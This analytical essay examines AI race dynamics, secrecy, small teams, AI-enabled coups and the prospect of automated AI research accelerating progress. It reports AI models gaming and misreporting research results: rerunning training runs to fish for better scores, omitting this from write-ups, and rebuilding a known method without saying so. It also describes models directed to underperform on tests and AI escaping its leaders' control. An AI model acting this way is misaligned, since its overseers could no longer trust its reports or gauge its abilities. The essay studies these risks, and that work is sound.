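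The fear came from public Soviet successes as well as from secrecy. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the impression that the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight had made on officials, legislators and the public since the summer of 1957. The CIA had an obvious interest in an explanation that spared its own estimates, but the point is fair, because the Soviet Union had shown the world its successes and hidden how few missiles it had deployed.

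Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a form of disclosure too, but they made matters worse because nobody could check them. He had little to gain by admitting that his government had only four launchers. A frontier developer could also have reason to leave false rumours uncorrected, because its investors and customers reward it for seeming to be ahead. A rival that believes the rumours may shorten its own safety tests to catch up with a system that doesn't exist. American scientists similarly feared a German lead when they began work on the atomic bomb.

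### Errors that outsiders would catch

Secrecy inside the American government helped the mistake persist. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it shared with few people. The committee responsible for judging the missile evidence couldn't examine the list until its chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, formally demanded the material behind an Air Force briefing. Analysts from several agencies then evaluated about 95 suspected locations. They confirmed one, the known test range, and rated four others as possible and twelve as undetermined. They considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The review was more useful to the people who had to decide whether to believe the Air Force than to the Air Force itself, which was unpersuaded and raised its forecasts later that year.

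Computer security specialists have dealt with the same problem for longer. They call protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. They accept that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because any flaws remain in the system whether or not its owner knows about them, and an attacker may find them first.

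Cryptographers look for flaws in new encryption methods by inviting others to attack them. When the US standards agency NIST chooses a new method, it requires designers to publish full descriptions of their candidates and lets researchers everywhere try to break them over several rounds. Researchers who broke an encryption scheme called SIDH found that their attack also worked against SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If a company had developed such a scheme in secret, its own staff would have had to find the flaw, and they might have been the people least inclined to look for it.

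This evidence comes from security professionals' accumulated experience, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of open and closed systems. Openness also often disappoints. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code helps only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly. Security researchers have learned to delay publication, usually telling the developer about a fault first and the public after there has been time to repair it. The comparison with AI is weaker where no repair is possible. For example, a company can't recall instructions for making a pathogen once they are public.

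In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped to write the 2013 race model, gives a further reason to think that secrecy harms safety work more than other research. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system either safer or more powerful, but Bostrom thinks developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because a system that doesn't work gives plainer feedback than one that is unsafe. Outsiders would then correct more errors about safety. They may also care more about it, since they don't profit from the system's performance. An unusually conscientious group might be better off without outside help, but Bostrom notes that most groups probably consider themselves unusually conscientious.

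### What secrecy can protect

Bostrom nonetheless makes a serious case for keeping some things secret. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front when the most dangerous systems are built. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI is finished. If several rivals are close behind, it might lose the lead in that time, perhaps to a less careful team. It might also lose the lead by using a safe version of the AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that is far ahead could use the slower version while it looks for something better.

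In the race model, hiding methods improves safety by lengthening a developer's lead. If secrecy stretches the lead from 0.05 to 0.25, then at an enmity of 0.5 the level of safety the developer can maintain rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Hiding capabilities changes only what rivals believe about the lead, and if the lead is large, revealing it would have calmed them. By this reasoning, a developer that is far ahead should guard its methods and let others verify its lead. One that is barely ahead would prefer to hide both. But if only developers with large leads revealed them, rivals would infer from silence that the race was close.

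A longer lead helps only if the developer uses it to improve safety. The leader in the model always does, because it wants to be as safe as it can without losing. A company might instead use the time to build an even more powerful system or to make money, and if it is secretive enough, outsiders won't know which it chose. Secrecy also makes it more likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Rivals who expect to be shut out have more reason to race, which corresponds to greater enmity in the model.

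Preventing theft is a simpler reason for secrecy. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Theft of a developer's methods would likewise shrink its lead, and the thief could use those methods without copying the safety precautions.

Bostrom's view of openness depends on what a developer would disclose. He favours openness about safety methods and risks, as long as it doesn't give away too much else. He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to hurry. He worries most about disclosing scientific ideas and source code. He sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities, which helps society to prepare but, he notes, made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. The later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues weakens that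 objection, at least for races in which luck plays a large part.

He also suggests that a project could begin in the open and close up later, since ideas published years before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway. But he points out that openness a developer can withdraw doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. The developer would also stop publishing just as its systems became dangerous, when outside critics would have the most to find.

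## Could a small team reach superhuman AI before anyone could intervene?

A dozen people in a rented office could hide an AI project far more easily than a large company could, but to build superhuman AI by themselves they would need a cheap technical breakthrough. A small team could also decide what a very large project does, which requires only that the team no longer depend on the project's other staff.

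### Yudkowsky and Hanson on UberTool

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one small project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, an event they called "foom". Their posts, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), begin with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It spends millions on improving them, keeps the results to itself, and gives its own developers each new version. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

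Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of rapidly improving tools, and he then led a skilled team that used its own inventions to make better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed because he lacked a key idea. He argued that even seeing modern software would have made little difference, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

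Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, meaning its output did too little to speed up its further work. A mouse helps a programmer work a little faster but doesn't make the programmer smarter, whereas an AI that designs AI improves the designer. He thought this difference, and the tendency of early gains to make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

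The two agreed on much of what determines how far a winner pulls ahead. A leader gains more if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, and less if rivals can find out what it is doing. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier leaps in the history of life. By this reasoning, a secretive project would get furthest ahead if superhuman AI depended on a few big ideas that it could keep secret.

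In a later passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson writes that the scenario requires one small team's AI to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together, including all other AI systems. So far, events have mostly fit Hanson's view. The leading systems come from large companies that drew on the published work of thousands of researchers, and no company has kept a decisive lead for long. But until recently people did nearly all AI research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when AI does it.

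The chance to intervene depends on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gradual progress would give governments time to get involved and let researchers test systems slightly below human ability, although no single actor would control the outcome. A sudden leap would come with little warning.

### A new and far cheaper algorithm

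In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes revived the small-team scenario without relying on self-improving AI. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doesn't expect today's large language models ever to become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome and changed only a little after humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

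Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He estimates that once a new algorithm did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, which a team of fifteen could finish in two years. He expects this stage to last two years at most and thinks a single training run might be enough. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same stage.

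If Byrnes is right, the developers might reach superintelligence while still exploring what they had built, before using it even within their own project. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, so governments that watched the giant data centres would learn little. A deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and used its lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

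The brain shows that general intelligence can run on modest resources, but building it may take many more steps. A short manual could explain the core of a language model, but engineers still needed years and enormous computing power to make one useful. Developers might also combine a new algorithm with existing language models, which would give them useful intermediate systems and give everyone else some warning. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require something that lets a system become impressive but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. His not seeing one is weak evidence, since nobody yet knows how the algorithm would work.

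To explain why nobody had found the missing algorithm, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. Byrnes was right that a long failure to solve a problem doesn't show that it has no solution. But the proof is evidence against his forecast that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. If AI helps to find the missing algorithm, the companies with the most AI have a good chance of finding it first.

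In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams more often disrupted a field with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. A small team might therefore discover Byrnes's algorithm but still need a large organisation to turn it into a working system.

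### Few people, but a big computer

The leading systems of 2026 need far more than one graphics card. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and adds that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. The most advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, and companies are planning data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Frontier developers employ thousands of people. OpenAI was reportedly raising another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Even if a company can conceal what it runs on its computers, the power lines, chip orders and investors are very hard to hide.

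Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) suggests how small such a project can be. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024. Its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it planned to release nothing before then. In July 2026, only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The true number may be higher, since staff at a secretive company have reason not to list it.

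SSI has a small staff and a lot of money. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, or about $210 million for each of its 33 employees. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion when the chip maker Nvidia bought a stake in July. Neither company disclosed the amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. Daniel Levy, one of SSI's founders, wrote, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." SSI said the money would let it multiply its computing power by ten within a year.

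In *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, the Chinese journalist 余 (2026) describes Sutskever as seeing diminishing returns from larger language models and looking for a method closer to how the brain learns. SSI therefore shares much of Byrnes's premise, but it wants a very large computer. It is also only partly secret, since its existence and funding are public but its methods and capabilities are not. Globes reported in August that it might soon unveil a language model after all.

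SSI's need for chips gave one outsider, Nvidia, a view of its work. 智东西 reports that Nvidia invested after close contact with SSI's confidential research. But Nvidia is now both a part-owner and a supplier, so it profits if SSI grows faster and is poorly placed to slow it down.

### When a large project needs few people

A small group could also control a large project. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. An AI project likewise depends on its researchers, any of whom can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

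A dangerous decision is much more likely to be exposed if many people know of it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, independently of the others. With n people, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten people, 28 per cent for 33, and more than 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

Colleagues do not act independently, so this check is weaker than it would be if they did. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Among those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent reported it before the sound cut off, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. An engineer at a large company can similarly assume that someone else will speak up. Staff who own shares may also want the company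 to move quickly.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research group Forethought, describes how automation could entirely remove the check that engineers provide by refusing orders. In one scenario, a developer creates an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system then carries out orders that the engineers might have refused. As models become more dangerous, the company also has good security reasons to let fewer employees use them, but its chief executive can demand an exemption.

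Eventually a few leaders could direct all of the research. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. Whatever its pace, this workforce could improve AI without anyone but the leaders knowing. The leaders could also instruct their models to underperform on tests so that outsiders would underestimate the models' abilities.

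Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly that such leaders could seize control of a country. Losing the check that human staff provide matters even if the leaders have no such ambition. With an AI workforce, a founder who shared Yudkowsky's old fear of directors losing their nerve would need far fewer colleagues willing to keep going.

One reply is that this describes AI well beyond the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. Automation will also be partial for a while. The people still needed during that time are hard to replace, and their refusal may matter more than it did when there were thousands of them.

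Automated research might even be easier to check than research done by people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers whom AI frees from routine work could spend the time on oversight. But the paper also warns that decisions about dangerous systems could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. For the logs to restrain those people, they must be reviewed by someone those people can't dismiss.

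The AI systems could also refuse some requests. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and to reject requests to bypass security or make later systems secretly loyal to one person. It also recommends security measures that even senior executives can't get around. These measures would restore some restraint, but they would do little to prevent legal but reckless decisions, such as skipping three months of safety tests to stay ahead of a rival.

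Leaders who replace their staff with AI would have fewer people to notice if it stopped obeying them. They would still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity, which a supplier or a government could cut off if it knew there was a reason to.

### How well would a few people decide?

If nobody else can object, much depends on the judgement of the people in charge. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined decisions made by small, closed groups, such as the decision by President Kennedy and his advisers to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, especially if they are under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who has made his preference clear. A secretive AI project racing against rivals could easily meet all of these conditions.

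The theory of groupthink is famous but not well proven. Janis knew how his cases had turned out when he chose them, which makes it easy to find signs of groupthink in the failures. Many of the advisers involved in the Bay of Pigs decision handled the Cuban missile crisis well the following year, and Janis cited that as a success. Experiments have also given little support to his claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, the closeness of the members made no difference, but teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts when their leader pressed for one answer early. In a small AI team, a founder who presses firm views may therefore harm decisions more than closeness among the members does.

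The evidence is better that groups make poor use of what only one member knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies in which members had to pool information to find the best option. Groups were eight times less likely to find it when the crucial facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all the facts. In an AI project, the crucial fact might be an odd test result that only one engineer has seen. These experiments mostly involved strangers with about an hour to decide, so they may exaggerate the problem for colleagues who have worked together for years.

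Small teams also have advantages. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to keep each other informed, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Ten people can all hear about a worrying result one morning and stop work that afternoon, and none of them can assume that another department is dealing with it. A large company might take weeks to spread the news and stop.

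Speed helps only if the team wants to stop, though. If it doesn't, an outsider who knows about the danger may not stop the project either. Several scientists outside China knew of He Jiankui's secret plan to create gene-edited babies, and he still went ahead.

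## How could AI that does AI research make progress accelerate out of control?

Even an outsider determined to stop a dangerous project needs time to find out about it and act. If AI systems did the research, that time could shrink with every new system, because each one would help build the next. How much it would shrink depends on whether the research gets harder faster than the systems get better at it.

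### The loop, step by step

At present, researchers use AI to write code, summarise papers and produce training data, but they mostly choose the experiments and judge the results themselves. This limits how much AI can speed up their work. If AI does a share p of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, a project runs 1/(1 − p) times as fast. However clever the AI is, the project runs twice as fast if AI does half the work and ten times as fast if it does 90 per cent. The last few tasks that only people can do therefore have a large effect on the project's speed.

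In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens once no such tasks remain:

1. A developer trains an AI system that can do every part of AI research, from choosing a question to training the next system.
2. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the same chips can then run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson put the figure at hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading system of early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years.
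3. The copies look for better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that surround a model.
4. Better software allows the same chips to run more copies or more capable ones.
5. The enlarged workforce goes back to step 3.

This loop doesn't require buying any chips, so outsiders couldn't tell from a project's power lines and chip orders whether its software was improving slowly or explosively. Eth and Davidson warn that such an explosion would soon make rules based on the amount of computing power out of date.

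At first, ten million copies of an AI system might do the work of only a few thousand experts, because each copy might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. But this gap would shrink as the software became more efficient. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and they guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

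### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

Suppose a computer can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

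Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers. Two AI researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both examples, which come from Eth and Davidson. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, because the workforce has doubled.

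The number r measures this balance. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research input doubles. Total input means all the research done on the problem so far, and a doubling in quality is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Software quality therefore grows as total input to the power r. To double quality, total input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

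2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

This is less than 1 if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Total for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 55 months |
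| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 29 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 6, 3.8, 2.4, 1.5 | 16 months |

At r = 1.5, a developer who spends three months testing a system at the start would see its software improve by about 40 per cent in the meantime. The fifth doubling takes only 2.4 months, so by the end of a three-month test at that stage, the newest software would be more than twice as good as the version being tested.

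If r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson give an example that starts with a system that can already do all AI research, with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

The doublings could not go on for ever, because signals take time to cross a chip and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Well before reaching such limits, researchers would probably use up the easier improvements. Then r would fall below 1, and each doubling would again take longer than the last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, therefore treat acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve. They compare it to the growth of the human population,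 which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then doubled in 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, and has since grown more slowly. Nobody knows how much AI software could improve beyond the first automated researchers before it reached its limits.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast total human effort grows. According to Eth and Davidson, the research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, using the number of researchers as its measure of effort. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way to find the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

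These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast. The number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, and the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. Researchers also had more and more computing power over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from bigger experiments. On the other hand, the estimates cover only efficiency, or getting the same result with less computing, and leave out new abilities, which have probably mattered more.

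Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for new abilities and limited computing power. They also cite Eth and Davidson's narrower range of 0.5 to 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes about 0.7 times as long. Davidson and colleagues think there is about an even chance that software improvements alone would make progress accelerate, if nobody deliberately slowed it. They call their work a rough research note, and the even odds are a judgement because the data are too thin to calculate them.

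If better software alone did not keep progress accelerating, better chips could. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75 per cent chance of acceleration if AI also designs the chips, and a 90 per cent chance if robots also build them. But chip factories take years to build, so the acceleration would start from a slower pace, and outsiders could see the construction.

### Not enough chips, not enough time

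The most common objection to a software explosion is that researchers need to run experiments as well as think. A million AI researchers who share the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments, and every chip that runs a researcher is unavailable for experiments.

A simple formula shows how limited computing power could stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the rate of research is proportional to L^a × C^(1 − a), where L is the amount of AI labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. If C is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of research by only 2^a. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, where r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates only if a × r is more than 1. At r = 1.5 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes 12 per cent longer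 than the last, so progress slows, whereas it would have accelerated if research depended on labour alone. At a = 0.8 it still accelerates, but less quickly than with labour alone.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software also doubled the number of useful experiments the chips could run, C would in effect grow as fast as L and the objection would disappear. Their reply depends largely on whether experiments that use little compute can answer the important questions. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out requires a run that uses a lot of compute.

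Training time is a separate obstacle. Suppose each generation of AI needs three months of research and three months of training, and only the research gets faster, taking half as long each time. The first four generations then take 6, 4.5, 3.75 and 3.4 months, and none can take less than three. If each generation doubled software quality, progress would approach a sixteenfold improvement every year, an alarming rate but one that would not keep accelerating.

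Developers could avoid part of this delay. More efficient methods shorten a training run if the developer doesn't use the savings to train a larger system. Some improvements, such as better tools or extra training of an existing model, don't need a full run. Eth and Davidson conclude that the two obstacles would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it means the most important quantity in the argument could be above or below 1.

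### How much research AI already does

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, whereas automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It says preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Its many authors include first author Alan Chan, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

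Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

The 26 per cent is Anthropic's own measurement. By the earlier formula, handing over that share would speed up a project by only about a third, even if AI did its part instantly. AI also helps with the remaining 74 per cent, so the actual gain could be larger. The rise from 1 per cent is more worrying than the level, but the share can't grow twenty-six-fold again because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

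Chan, Hinton and the other GovAI authors also warn that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose two developers follow the same path with r = 1.5, but one starts six months later. Six months after the leader starts, its software is twice as good as its rival's. It is nearly five times as good after 20 months and about 25 times as good after 26. In the 2013 race model, a longer lead lets the front-runner take more care. Yet the prospect of such a lead would also give everyone more reason to race beforehand, and the GovAI authors fear that it could provoke international conflict. They want governments to monitor automated research and prepare ways to constrain it.

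Other measures of AI's contribution can overstate it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, writing in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, also found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a standard programming benchmark.

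### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Output per person is a poor guide to how fast a company's models improve, but outsiders usually have little other evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR much better evidence, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased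 models itself. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

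The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. But the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

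Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was. However, data from unreleased models suggest that the acceleration was sustained. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal ones make that hard to believe. Outsiders who saw only the public models would have missed much of the acceleration.

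METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 times the original pace. The rest comes from such things as hiring, which one researcher named as probably the biggest factor. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

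The interviews suggest that AI helps by speeding up programming. Brinsa describes one researcher who used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and who now tries far more of them. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One would expect the gap between 12 and 2 if programming had become quick while training runs, computing power and the choice of good ideas still slowed people down.

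In METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The assessment is good evidence that AI helps people work faster, but it provides little evidence about r, which matters once AI does the research. A one-time doubling of speed is also compatible with an r below 1.

Whether the acceleration will continue depends on bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public has to trust METR on this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and the forecasts. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".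 Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

That explanation is plausible, since a description of how to do AI research faster would help rivals. But readers are left unable to check a finding that METR itself is very unsure about. The assessment's independence was also limited in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

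Still, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low.

### A discovery the models could not repeat

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI examined whether a model can carry out a whole research project and discover something new. Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.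 Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

Sol and Fable 5 both fell far short of SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

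Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their written reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention its own.

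Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

This was a single task, and it was demanding because SDPO is a published success and many human projects fail. Companies have also released stronger models since, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse than the recent ones they tested. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loop could already run without people. A company that let these models direct its research would have had to check every result, which would have taken much of the time it hoped to save. If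 it skipped the checks, it might build its next system on improvements that did not exist.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies and offers a reason why agents have had more impressive results on other tests. Most evaluations use narrow tasks whose success a computer can easily verify. Real research also involves deciding what is worth trying and what a messy result means.

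Epoch's findings and METR's are compatible, because a company can double its pace by giving good researchers AI that programs very fast, even if that AI can't run a project itself. Researchers still make some of the choices, and handing those over to AI would let it improve AI without them.

### Forecasts of full automation

Some forecasters expect this handover soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its research. If the trend holds, Anthropic's model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the work could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Because Todd relies on Anthropic's own data, his forecast is not much of an independent check on METR's finding. Mowshowitz adds that research has reached double speed several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

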